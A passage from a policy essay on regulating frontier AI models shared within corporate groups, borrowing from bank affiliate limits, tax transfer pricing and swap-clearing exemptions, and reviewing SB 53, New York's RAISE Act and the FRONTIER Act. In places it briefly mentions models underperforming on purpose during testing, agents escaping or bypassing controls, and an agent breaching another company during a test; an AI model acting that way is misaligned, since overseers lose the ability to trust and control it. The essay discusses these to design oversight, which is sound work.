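In August 2007, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve temporarily let Citibank lend up to $25 billion to its brokerage affiliate, about 30% of the bank's capital and three times the normal limit. One can defend this as a way to keep credit flowing in a panic, but it exposed the insured bank to its affiliate when the limits mattered most. In 2010 Congress kept the Federal Reserve's power to grant exemptions but required it to notify the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which has 60 days to object if an exemption would pose an unacceptable risk to the insurance fund.

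An AI law could forbid Lab to transfer a frontier model to an affiliate with weaker safeguards. The banking rules suggest how to write the details:

- Someone independent should evaluate Sister's security and monitoring before the transfer, as with low-quality assets.
- The rule should look at who benefits. If Lab gives the model to an outside contractor, who runs it in Sister's systems for Sister's business, the law should treat Sister as a recipient.
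- If the AI regulator can waive the ban, an agency with a different job should be able to object. A company will most want a waiver when a rival is ahead or a government customer is in a hurry, and those are poor conditions for one official to decide alone.

The law would need to define "weaker." Sister may guard its servers better than Lab does but barely monitor what the model does on them, and no formula can weigh one safeguard against the other. The drafter could require the recipient to match Lab on each safeguard separately. Lab might then lower its own standards, so the law would also need to set a minimum.

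The percentage caps are harder to apply to AI models. Each loan adds a little to a bank's exposure, so limiting the total makes sense. But one copy of a model's weights gives Sister everything the model can do, and 10% of a copy is not a meaningful limit. A cap could work for access, for example by limiting how much computing power Sister may use to run the model on Lab's servers.

Section 23B, a companion to section 23A, generally requires a bank to get terms from an affiliate at least as good as those it would get from an unrelated company in a comparable deal. If no comparable deal exists, the terms must be ones the bank would offer an unrelated company in good faith. The section covers sales of assets to an affiliate and payments to it for services. It also covers deals with third parties in which an affiliate has a financial interest or takes part, according to the text on govinfo.

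A regulator could apply this test to AI safeguards by asking whether Lab would have given the same model, with the same permissions, to an unrelated company with Sister's security. Developers sell access to outsiders under usage rules, filters and logging, which gives the regulator a basis for comparison. Unreleased models offer fewer comparisons, although Anthropic's limited offer of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity partners suggests that some exist. However, the standard can't be stricter than market practice, so if competition leads every developer to apply weak safeguards to customers, Lab could apply weak safeguards to Sister too.

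### Changing the price afterward

Tax authorities let related companies deal with each other but can adjust the price they charge, called the transfer price, when calculating tax. Suppose a US lab licenses software to its Irish subsidiary for $10 million when an unrelated company would have paid $50 million. The lab has moved $40 million of profit to Ireland, where the tax rate is lower. Under section 482 of the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS can move that income back to the United States.

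The method works well for goods that unrelated companies also trade, but badly for unique technology, because nobody else has bought the same thing. In 1986 Congress therefore added a sentence requiring payment for transferred intangible property, such as patents and software, to be "commensurate with the income" the property produces.

The U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) concerns such a transfer. In September 2010 Facebook, now called Meta, gave its Irish subsidiary the rights to its technology, user relationships and brand everywhere outside the United States and Canada. The two companies agreed to share the cost of future development. Facebook valued its contribution at $6.3 billion. The IRS valued it at $13.88 billion in 2016 and at $19.945 billion by the trial, according to EY's *Tax Court rules for first time that income method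 is valid* (2025).

Both sides' figures depended on forecasts. The IRS used the "income method," in which an expert projects the profits from the property and discounts them, because delayed and uncertain profits are worth less today. The result is very sensitive to the discount rate. For example, $1 billion of profit ten years away is worth about $196 million now at a rate of 17.7%, but about $295 million at 13%.

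The court decided in May 2025 that the IRS had chosen the right method but used the wrong numbers. Among other changes, the court used Facebook's 17.7% discount rate and removed some speculative revenue from the projections. It arrived at $7.786 billion, about $1.5 billion more than Facebook had reported. That increase was only 11% of what the IRS had sought.

The court also rejected Facebook's argument that the price must reflect what unrelated companies would have agreed. According to EY's summary, the court read the 1986 sentence to require payment in line with the income from the actual transaction. This is somewhat encouraging for people drafting AI laws, because a law can regulate a transfer with no market comparison if it names something else to measure.

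### When the property proves more valuable than expected

The IRS can also review the price of a transfer years later. Under the "periodic adjustments" rule in the eCFR, it compares the profits the company forecast when it set the price with the profits the property has actually earned. If total profits so far are between 80% and 120% of the forecast, and the company meets some other conditions, the IRS leaves the price unchanged. Otherwise, it may adjust the price.

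In the regulation's example, USdrug licenses a migraine drug to its European subsidiary for five years and forecasts total profits of 1,400. If the actual total is 1,450, or 104% of the forecast, the IRS leaves the royalty unchanged. If it is 2,850, or 204%, the IRS may raise the royalty for the year under examination, using the earlier years' profits as evidence but not reopening those years. The IRS makes no adjustment if the difference was caused by an extraordinary event beyond the company's control, such as an earthquake that damaged a factory. If the company meets the conditions in each of the first five years, the IRS won't adjust the royalty in any later year.

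*Periodic Adjustments and the Arm's Length Standard* (Blessing, 2025), a memorandum from the IRS's lawyers, gives two reasons for using hindsight. A company knows far more about its own technology than the IRS does, and even an honest company finds it hard to forecast profits from something unique. The memorandum also interprets narrowly the exception for unforeseen events in a similar cost-sharing rule. Under this interpretation, the exception doesn't apply if a company thought a new use for a drug was possible but left it out of the forecast as too unlikely. The memorandum isn't binding precedent, and it presents only the IRS's side.

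An AI law could require companies to reassess a model after a transfer in much the same way. At the handover, Lab would record what it expects the model to be able to do under Sister's control. Suppose Lab expects the model to complete 20 of 100 hacking test tasks, but it completes 34 after Sister connects it to new tools and trains it further. With a 20% margin, any score above 24 would trigger a new risk assessment, and Sister would have to restrict the model until Lab finished the assessment. A score far below the forecast might also deserve attention, because a model can underperform on purpose.

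Some of the tax exceptions would be mistakes here. A model is no less dangerous because the danger came from an earthquake or an unforeseen discovery. Foreseeability should affect whether Lab pays a penalty, but not whether it has to reassess. Five uneventful years should not lead to a permanent exemption either, because a new tool can change an old model's capabilities within a day.

The tax version also has the advantage of measuring profit, which is what the law taxes. Hacking tests measure a model's capability, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, what it can reach and how well people monitor it. There is no market price for the risk of a catastrophe, as there is for a model's output. The regulator would have to combine test scores with evidence such as near misses and monitoring failures, and use judgment in places where the IRS can often calculate an answer.

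### How well the tax rules work

Periodic adjustments have a poor record. *Dreaming of Infallibility* (Bettge, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) says they had been "little more than a curiosity" for over three decades. Their first big test may be the same Facebook transfer. In September 2025 the IRS demanded another $15.89 billion in tax from Meta for 2017 to 2019, plus interest and penalties, according to *Income Taxes*, a note in Meta's annual accounts. The largest item concerns the 2010 transfer. Meta petitioned the Tax Court in December (TaxProf Blog, *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court*, 2025), arguing that the May ruling had already settled the matter.

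Meta and the IRS are still arguing about what the transfer was worth, 16 years after it took place. By June 2026 Meta was calling the new case a "do-over" (Moses, 2026, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). The IRS replied in August that the two cases are not identical (Moses, 2026, *Meta's Litigation Distinct From Facebook's, IRS Says*).

Other cases have taken as long. The Tax Court upheld about $9 billion of adjustments against Coca-Cola for 2007 to 2009, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Will Coca-Cola's $9 Billion Transfer Pricing Tax Court Loss Be Overturned*. The company has had to pay $6 billion in tax and interest and could owe another $14 billion, Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026) reports. Coca-Cola appealed, and the appeal judges questioned both sides in June 2026, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Judges Question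 Coke's View Of IRS As Arbitrary*. Another appeals court had ruled for the manufacturer 3M in October 2025, limiting the IRS's power to reallocate income from foreign affiliates, according to Bloomberg Tax's *3M Case Marks Pathway for Coca-Cola's Transfer Pricing Victory* (2025).

Three tax specialists, Stephen Curtis, Reuven Avi-Yonah and David Chamberlain, blame the way the IRS works. In the article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Facebook Decision Enables IRS To Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta* (2025), they point out that examiners usually take one company at a time and look for whatever they can find, and that nobody tells them when a company's published figures suggest a large problem. They want a small team of specialists to search for likely cases. They think as much as a trillion dollars of unpaid tax, interest and penalties could be at stake, but they advocate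 more enforcement and their figure is hard to check. The proposal is still sensible, and it would suit an AI regulator, which will have few staff and a short list of companies.

Companies still shift profits on a very large scale. The economists Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2022 that multinationals moved 37% of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2019, up from less than 2% in the 1970s. Other economists think the underlying data count some profits twice. Section 482 and similar laws elsewhere may have reduced profit shifting, since nobody knows how much more companies would have shifted without them. But even a much lower figure would mean that a well-funded company with good lawyers can usually find a price that is hard to overturn. A rule that lets Lab assess the risk of its own transfers, and leaves the regulator to prove Lab wrong later,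 would give Lab the same advantage.

### A copied model stays with the giver

If a bank lends its affiliate $100 million, it has $100 million less to lend to anyone else, which gives it some reason to be careful. The loan also leaves a trace, because the money has to appear somewhere in both companies' accounts. In 2001, Enron's accountants could reconstruct what the company's 1997 accounts should have shown. If Lab copies its weights to Sister, Lab still has the weights, however many copies it makes, so it doesn't have that reason to be careful. If it forgets to record a copy, its accounts will still balance.

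A copy of a model is also hard to take back, whereas a bank can demand repayment of a loan. Lab can ask Sister to delete the weights, but it can't be sure that no engineer kept a backup. If Sister has already used the model to train another, deleting the original leaves the second model intact.

If Sister's staff use a model on Lab's servers, Lab can see how much they use it, limit what it may do, and cut them off the same day. A drafter could therefore let Lab open access first and report it soon afterward, and require a reassessment if the model proves more capable than expected. Lab should have to show that Sister's safeguards are good enough before it sends Sister any copy of the model's weights, because every later remedy depends on Sister's cooperation.

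## Setting conditions on research and intra-group exemptions

If a rule covers both a lab's internal use and its sister company's, companies will ask for exemptions, and some of their reasons will be good. The drafter can exempt a company from a duty on the condition that it takes a less burdensome measure that protects the same people.

### The case for exempting internal use

Researchers make many model variants solely for experiments and soon discard most of them. If a lab makes 50 variants a day, and a rule requires a 24-hour review like the one for Mythos Preview before anyone runs a variant, the lab needs 50 reviews a day. Kwon and Casper favor more oversight, but they accept that poorly scoped rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

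The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed SB 53, makes a broader version of this argument. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), it urges states to support research instead of driving innovation elsewhere, but it doesn't make a separate case for internal use.

The argument has little force against the current US texts, because none of them requires a company to get approval before using a model internally. It matters more for stricter proposals, such as Dario Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. METR's proposal for tests before *widespread* internal use already allows early experiments.

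Industry's second concern is secrecy. CCIA objects that SB 53 makes developers justify their redactions, and would prefer that the law not require them to disclose trade secrets or security details at all. Kwon and Casper also take this concern seriously, because competitors could learn secrets through a leak, a public records request or a security breach. A report on where Lab's monitoring fails would also help a thief. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already check confidential information, though this requires secure facilities and expert staff.

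The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let a developer redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. The developer would have to explain each redaction, keep the redacted material for five years and send the Under Secretary of Commerce a full copy. This answers most of the objection that disclosure would help competitors. But one office would then hold the secrets of every frontier developer, so it should collect no more detail than its staff will use.

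The third argument is that employees are not the public. Kwon and Casper write that companies accept weaker safeguards on internal models partly because they control the environment and know who the users are. That is a fair reason to drop some customer protections, such as filters against offensive answers, but a poor one for ignoring catastrophic risk, because an agent that escapes or a thief who copies the weights can harm people outside the company. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face during a test.

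One of CCIA's complaints about New York's 2025 bill was that a developer can't assess the risk of speculative uses by third parties. This is an argument against an internal-use exemption, because internal use is the easiest case to assess: the developer knows what the model is for and what it can access.

These arguments justify sparing early work from repeated reviews and keeping reports confidential, but not exempting companies from securing weights or reporting incidents. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may be a more valuable target than anything the company has released, while competition pushes companies to skimp on protections such as isolated networks, which cost money and slow the work.

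### The exemption for swaps between affiliates

US derivatives law has a well-developed conditional exemption for corporate groups. A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. Since the 2008 financial crisis, companies have had to "clear" many standard swaps, meaning that a clearinghouse stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both, so that each still gets paid if the other fails.

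In April 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exempted swaps between affiliates from clearing (17 CFR 50.52). Corporate groups had argued that these swaps only move risk within the group and let one company deal with the market on behalf of the rest. The CFTC agreed that the swaps help groups manage risk, but did not consider them harmless. Affiliates generally aren't liable for each other's debts, so a group in trouble may let one company fail to save the others. The CFTC's example was Residential Capital, a mortgage company that went bankrupt in 2012 while its parent, Ally Financial, stayed solvent.

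The exemption therefore has conditions. The table lists the main ones, with a possible counterpart for a model that Lab shares with Sister.

| Condition in the swaps rule | Counterpart for a shared model |
|---|---|
| One company owns most of the other, or a third company owns most of both | The same test, which a 50-50 joint venture fails |
| The majority owner's consolidated accounts include the companies it owns | The same test, which accountants already apply |
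| The companies put their trading terms in writing | A written agreement on who may use the model, for what, and with which safeguards |
| A central program monitors and manages the risk | One team that can cut off access in both companies |
| The companies report that they are using the exemption and how they will meet their obligations | A notice to the regulator that names the model and both companies |
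| Each company clears its swaps with outsiders, unless another exemption applies | If Sister lets an outsider use the model, the group owes everything Lab would have owed |

A company with publicly traded shares must also confirm that a committee of its board approved the use of uncleared swaps. Adding a similar requirement to an AI law would take little effort and would prevent directors from claiming later that they knew nothing about the arrangement.

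The last row of the table matters most because it keeps a group from using the exemption to pass an outsider's risk to the US bank. Suppose a US bank's London affiliate makes an uncleared $1 billion swap with a foreign fund, then makes a matching swap with the US bank. If the fund fails, the affiliate may be unable to pay the US bank, and the loss reaches the bank through the exempt swap. To prevent this, the rule requires the affiliate to clear its swap with the fund.

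Two advocacy groups, Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, wanted the CFTC to require 100% ownership. Americans for Financial Reform warned that banks would otherwise set up joint ventures to trade with each other without clearing. The CFTC kept the majority test, but the condition on outsiders seems to block the simplest version of this workaround. If one bank owns 51% of a venture and another owns 49%, the first bank can trade with the venture without clearing, but the second bank is an outsider, so the venture must clear its trades with that bank.

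Many countries had no comparable clearing law, so the 2013 rule let some foreign affiliates exchange collateral daily with their affiliates instead of clearing their swaps with outsiders, but only until March 11, 2014. Some of the expected foreign laws weren't in place by then, and CFTC staff kept the alternative available through a series of letters. CFTC's *Exemption from the Swap Clearing Requirement for Certain Affiliated Entities* (2020) made it permanent, about seven years after it was introduced as an 11-month concession. If an AI law has a temporary exemption, the drafter should specify who can extend it and require them to publish their reasons.

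The CFTC kept one limit on scale. A US company may use the alternative for affiliates in countries outside a list of major markets only if its swaps with those affiliates are no more than 5% of all its swaps subject to clearing. A company with $200 billion of swaps subject to clearing in a quarter could have up to $10 billion with those affiliates.

In 2019, about 110 entities in the US and 70 abroad used the exemption. The foreign figures show only that companies used the alternative, though the CFTC took them as a sign that it was working. The agency conceded that the conditions protect the financial system less well than clearing would.

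### How banks removed a word and left the rules

A related part of the swaps rules failed because banks could escape it by editing their contracts. The CFTC's 2013 policy on foreign trading covered a US bank's overseas affiliate if the parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. Nearly all such swaps had a guarantee at the time. But according to *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), a footnote limited "guarantee" to explicit promises of support, which banks could remove.

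Banks then asked their clients to sign contracts without the guarantee. An affiliate without a guarantee had to follow fewer rules than a guaranteed affiliate or a foreign branch (Treasury & Risk, 2014). Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* describes one large US bank that removed guarantees from its London affiliate's swaps with around 20 foreign dealers. A derivatives lawyer told Levinson that the five largest US banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014.

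The effect showed up quickly in trading data. US banks' monthly trading with other dealers in euro interest rate swaps fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. By December 2014, some US swaps markets had lost 95% of their volume in less than two years. Levinson reports that the banks were still trading as much as before but were booking the trades through London affiliates, so they appeared in the data as European.

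Better Markets (2014) argued that removing the word removed little of the risk, because a parent would rescue its affiliate anyway, as the 2008 crisis had shown. The banks' lawyer, Edward Rosen, said that they had acted lawfully and in line with the agency's stated policy. Bank executives added that European trading venues were shutting them out to avoid US rules. An industry memo argued that regulators should encourage the change, because a parent that gives no guarantee brings less risk back to its home country.

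Clients who believed that the parents would no longer pay should have demanded better prices, but investors told Levinson that prices hardly moved. That fits Better Markets' view, though clients may also have had no bargaining power. JP Morgan, for example, told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank.

CFTC chairman Timothy Massad proposed to cover the offshore units of large US banks even where the parent had made no explicit promise, as Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* reported. Under the agency's proposal of June 29, 2015, coverage depended on whether a US parent included the affiliate in its consolidated accounts. According to *Double standards*, an article on Risk.net, this would have brought affiliates back under the rules on collateral for uncleared swaps, but not the rules on clearing and trading. Lawyers doubted that the CFTC could do even that,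 as *CFTC casts margin net to catch US banks’ affiliates* reported. The agency adopted a consolidation test for collateral in 2016.

A guarantee was a poor test because both sides could delete it without changing who would probably pay in a crisis. Removing an affiliate from consolidated accounts is much harder, since the parent would normally have to give up control. People drafting AI rules face the same problem with words such as "research", "evaluation" and "confidential", which a company can write into any contract. An exemption should depend on facts that are hard to change, such as who relies on the model's work and what the model can access.

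### A research exemption

California's and New York's laws have no general research exemption, while the EU's AI Act has two of disputed width. A US drafter who wants one could start with this wording:

- **Purpose:** the exemption covers running a model in order to learn about it or about AI models in general. It ends when anyone relies on the model's output for other work, or when the model can change production code or start a training run.
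- **Limit:** it lasts 30 days from the first run and covers a fixed amount of computing.
- **Notice:** the developer tells the regulator when the period starts and when it ends, in a page or less.

The reliance test deals with a model that helps build its successor. Kwon and Casper observe that the company describes such a model as research although its function is operational. Under this wording, the exemption depends on the model's function, so it doesn't apply.

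Lab could still try to claim the research exemption for ordinary work. If its engineers use a new model to write code all day, Lab could call this a study of how people work with AI. The study would be real, but it would also produce real code. A regulator could distinguish research from ordinary work only by checking where the code went, so Lab should have to keep records of what it did with the output.

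A lab could also fine-tune the model on day 29 and call the result a new model. The 30-day limit should therefore apply to a model and everything derived from it. The computing limit should be a fixed amount because a percentage, like the 5% in the swaps rule, would give the largest companies the largest exemption.

Thirty days is far too short for some valuable research. A team that studies how a model reaches its answers may need to work with the same model for a year. Safety researchers also train models to deceive so they can learn to detect deception, and they can't do this with every safeguard on. The drafter could lift the time limit for models that run on an isolated network with no access to the company's other systems. Some researchers would find isolation inconvenient, but it addresses the danger more directly than a time limit does.

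### Access for "developing or evaluating"

Under the US texts, access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model is not deployment. Without this exclusion, a developer would have to publish its transparency report, including the part on outside evaluators, before those evaluators had finished their tests.

An exemption for evaluation could also cover ordinary commercial use, because any customer can evaluate a model. Suppose a lab gives 2,000 companies a new model for six months, and they use it in their businesses and answer a monthly questionnaire. The lab learns a great deal and may sincerely call this an evaluation, but the companies are using an ordinary product and the lab publishes no report.

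The phrase "primary purpose" doesn't clearly resolve this, because the definition doesn't specify whose purpose counts. A lab may want feedback while its customers want their work done. A better purpose test would be based on how the recipient may use the model's output. A recipient that may use it only to test or improve the model is an evaluator, and one that can use it in its own business is a user. The one exception should be for dangers that testing reveals. For example, a software company that finds a serious flaw in its own code while testing a model should be free to fix it.

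The drafter could limit each recipient's access to 90 days and cap the number of people who have it. Within 72 hours of giving access, Lab would tell the regulator who the recipient is, what the recipient will test and whether the recipient holds the weights. Lab should also have to include this access in its internal-use summaries. Otherwise, the activity could count as neither deployment nor internal use, as when Sister's engineers continue training Lab's model.

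A developer might use the 90-day limit as an excuse to cut off an evaluator who had started to find embarrassing problems. The regulator should therefore be able to extend access at the evaluator's request as well as the developer's. Government evaluators could be exempt from the limit, because they can protect secrets and have no product to build.

### Confidential deployment

There is a good case for the FRONTIER Act's clause on confidential deployment, which lets a developer delay its public report if recipients must keep the model confidential for security reasons. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's maintainers need access to the model before attackers learn what it can do. An intelligence agency may need to hide that it has a model at all. The bill handles these cases better than a plain exemption would, because an official gets the full report at the start.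 The bill's ban on false statements also appears to cover that report.

But the bill lets developers redact published reports to protect security, so delaying publication is necessary only when the existence of the deployment is itself sensitive or when a redacted report would still reveal too much. The bill doesn't limit delays to those cases. Nearly every business contract has a confidentiality clause, and most companies can give some security reason for the clause. A lab could offer a model to 500 banks for "cyber defense" and keep the report private as long as it never offered the model openly.

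The bill also leaves some uncertainty about who would read the report. The Under Secretary must review reports on incidents and internal-use risk, and state attorneys general have a right to receive them. The confidential deployment clause is in a different subsection, and on a plain reading neither the duty nor the right applies to reports under it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a report on a model for a federal agency might omit the agency's own use.

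Congress could fix most of these problems with a few changes. To meet the purpose test, the developer would have to explain why redaction isn't enough. A delay would last 180 days, and the Under Secretary could renew it after reviewing the report. The notice would list the recipients. Each year, the Under Secretary would publish the number of delayed reports without naming anyone.

A fixed period can also cause harm, because some organizations take years to repair old software and publishing on day 181 could expose them. Renewal solves this only if the Under Secretary carefully considers each request. An official who sees only the developer's reasons for secrecy may approve every request, so a second agency should be able to object, as in banking.

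### An outside startup with an unreleased model

In November 2026, an outside company used an unreleased model in a way that is hard to classify. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used a research system it had developed to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones on random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a run on the startup's own infrastructure that used "a non-public Anthropic model" and produced a complete proof on the third day.

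PSI did not name the model, and Anthropic did not answer Business Insider's request for comment, according to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider story. The account doesn't give the terms of access, but it describes PSI's system as calling the model, which suggests but doesn't prove that the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers.

Internal use is the worst fit because PSI is a separate company, and neither account suggests that Anthropic controls it or hired it to do this work. Unless one of those is true, PSI was not using the model for the work of the company that built it.

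Deployment fits better because PSI appears to be a third party and used the model. Under SB 53, a transparency report would then be due by the time PSI got access, if the model was a new or substantially modified frontier model. Anthropic may already have published a report that covers it, but nobody can check without knowing which model PSI used.

The exclusion for "developing or evaluating" might also apply. PSI set out to solve open problems and went on to related ones after it had the proof, which looks like ordinary research use, but Anthropic may have opened access mainly to learn how its model performs on hard mathematics. PSI was a user if the legal test is the recipient's purpose or who keeps the output. If the test is the developer's purpose, the theorem is not evidence either way.

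Confidential deployment would fit this case poorly even if the FRONTIER Act were law, because a theorem about quantum computing is not an obvious security reason for confidentiality and PSI announced its access publicly. Neither account shows that Anthropic or PSI broke a rule.

A full public report may be more than the public needs when one startup runs a model for a few days. On the other hand, Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview when it offered that model only to selected partners, so limited access and publication can go together. A drafter could take a middle course and delay the report for a small number of outside partners if the developer meets these conditions:

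- It keeps the weights on its own servers and logs what the partners do.
- No more than 200 people outside the company have access at any time.
- It notifies the regulator before access begins, naming the model and each partner.
- No partner passes access on to anyone else.
- It publishes the full report within 60 days of the first partner's access, whether or not it has released the model.

The limit counts people because a single partner could have 100,000 employees. But one person can direct thousands of copies of a model, so the drafter should also limit computing power. The 60 days should run from the first partner's access because Lab could otherwise rotate partners forever. A startup in PSI's position could do its work under these terms, and the regulator would know which model the startup was using. If the developer had handed over the weights, it would owe the full report immediately.

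## Finding out what companies run internally and who owns them

A regulator can enforce conditions like these only if it knows which companies build frontier models, who owns them, and what they run internally. Most of that information has to come from the companies, so drafters must decide what companies have to file, who checks it, and what happens if they don't file.

### Ownership filings

Section 1428 of New York's RAISE Act lists what large frontier developers must include in the disclosure statement they will have to file from January 1, 2027. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. Developers that file also share the cost of the office that administers the act.

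If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is someone who actually benefits from or controls a stake, even if the shares are in someone else's name. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose Parent owns 80% of Lab, and the investment fund owns the other 20% and has a veto over Lab's budget. If Parent is private, Lab must name both. If Parent's shares trade on a stock exchange, the section doesn't specify what Lab must disclose. Lab can argue that it need only name Parent, which would leave the state unaware of the fund. The state could reply that Lab itself is still privately held, so the 5% rule applies too.

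The threshold is higher because securities law already requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves. But that rule would reveal Parent's shareholders, not the fund's direct stake in Lab. It also doesn't cover non-voting shares. In 2025, for example, Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights. New York would require Anthropic to name an owner of that size as a private company, but not as a listed one. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for a share listing, which leaked in September.

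The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses the same two thresholds but would require renewal every year. A developer without a current statement would owe $10,000 a day, compared with $1,000 a day in New York. The sponsors added this filing between June and July, as their June draft had none, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to keep current filings on ownership and business information, while California's SB 53 has no equivalent.

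A regulator would learn little about internal use from the items listed in the New York law or the federal bill. A developer names its owners but not the companies that it or its parent owns, so Sister and the joint venture don't appear. It doesn't have to report vetoes, rights to appoint directors, or management contracts. The OpenAI Foundation would appear as one large shareholder among several, with nothing to show that it chooses the board. A developer also doesn't have to list its models. A change in a model's ownership triggers a renewal, but Lab still owns its model after it copies the weights to Sister, so copying them doesn't trigger one.

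New York could fix much of this without a new law, because section 1428 lets the responsible office decide what else the statement must contain. The federal bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce control over the "form and manner" of the statement, which is a weaker basis for demanding new facts, so Congress should list them. Two additions would help most:

- a chart of every company under the same ultimate parent, with each holder's votes, vetoes and rights to appoint directors or managers
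- a list of every model above the computing threshold, released or not, with the date internal use began and the companies that hold a copy or have access

The tax system already collects some of this information from multinationals. On Form 5471, Americans who own or help run foreign companies report dealings between related companies and, in some cases, attach a chart of the ownership chain. But a list of unreleased models is more sensitive than an ownership chart. New York's act requires the office to publish the names of developers that have filed, and expressly withholds only their contact details. The office should therefore promise to keep the list confidential before asking developers for it.

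A lab that has decided it isn't a large frontier developer, perhaps because it defines its affiliates narrowly, won't file anything. The regulator would have to find it by other means, such as asking chip sellers and cloud companies which customers have bought or rented enough computing power to train a frontier model.

### What an internal-use summary has to contain

Once a regulator knows which companies to watch, it needs to know what they are running. The internal-use summary is supposed to provide this, but the laws specify very little about its contents. SB 53 lists what belongs in a public transparency report but describes the confidential summary in a single sentence, which sets no minimum for what the summary must include. The state reproduces that sentence on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, next to its channel for submissions.

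The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the subject further, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If Lab's coding agent broke into a supplier's servers and did $20 million in damage, the harm would be far below the threshold. A careful assessor would treat the break-in as a warning of something worse, but Lab could omit it if its own assessment had omitted it.

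Lab could arguably comply by writing, "This quarter we assessed catastrophic risk from internal use under our framework and found it to be low." That sentence omits how many models Lab runs, whether any of them is better than its public ones, and what they can access. If the sentence were misleading, Lab would be violating another part of the act, but the state would have no way to tell.

Neither the number nor the contents of the summaries California has received appear to be public, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, so a large developer on the default schedule would have owed about three summaries by early December. California will publish anonymized annual reports from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), but these cover safety incidents. New York's annual report, which starts a year later,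 may also include anything its office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so the office could publish at least the number of companies that filed and the number of models they described.

Companies can reveal more than this without obvious harm. Anthropic's public risk report, which covers the period up to July 15, 2026, describes an internal-only "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. A regulator would learn more from that comparison than from what SB 53 clearly requires. A drafter could ask for such a comparison in every summary, along with each model's permissions, the computing power used to run it, any change since the previous summary, and any time it bypassed a control. The questions should also cover affiliates, so that Lab's summary includes what Sister does with the model.

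### Auditors and licensed assessors

A regulator that receives a good summary still has to decide whether to believe it. California and New York have no outside check. Illinois requires a yearly audit but, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes, doesn't license the auditors. The FRONTIER Act has two separate checks.

Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had complied with its own framework. The developer could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer could insist that it read the records on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would publish a redacted version and a summary.

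A developer could still pass by following an undemanding framework. For example, a company with 3,000 employees could have a framework that calls for a review only when 5,000 employees use a model, so no review would be required.

For very large developers, licensed assessors would also judge whether the framework is adequate. The bill calls them independent verification organizations and expressly extends their work to risks from internal use. They would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the assessor would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. In Lab's case, this would help with the nightly updates that add up to a different model between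 quarterly summaries.

Still, the bill has some problems. An assessor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For an internal model, the estimate of benefits such as faster research comes largely from the company itself, and a company that expects enormous benefits could justify a great deal of risk. The duty also begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor with capacity to take on the work, so it never begins if nobody qualifies. The July bill covers only very large developers, whereas the June draft would have covered every large developer.

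The developer chooses its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. But an assessor can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had already identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix. This gives it a reason to report every weakness it finds. The bill also makes assessors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for willful misconduct, so the main deterrent to leniency has to be the threat of losing the license. I expect that threat to matter less because a few developers supply nearly all of an assessor's income.

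An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a company's internal use of a model, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and would normally extend to models trained largely on the suspended one. The bill's faulty definition of "affiliate" might exclude a parent that owns the lab directly, but the order would also bind anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with the developer. But the order would have to identify the model, which is another reason to require a list.

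### What the White House accord adds

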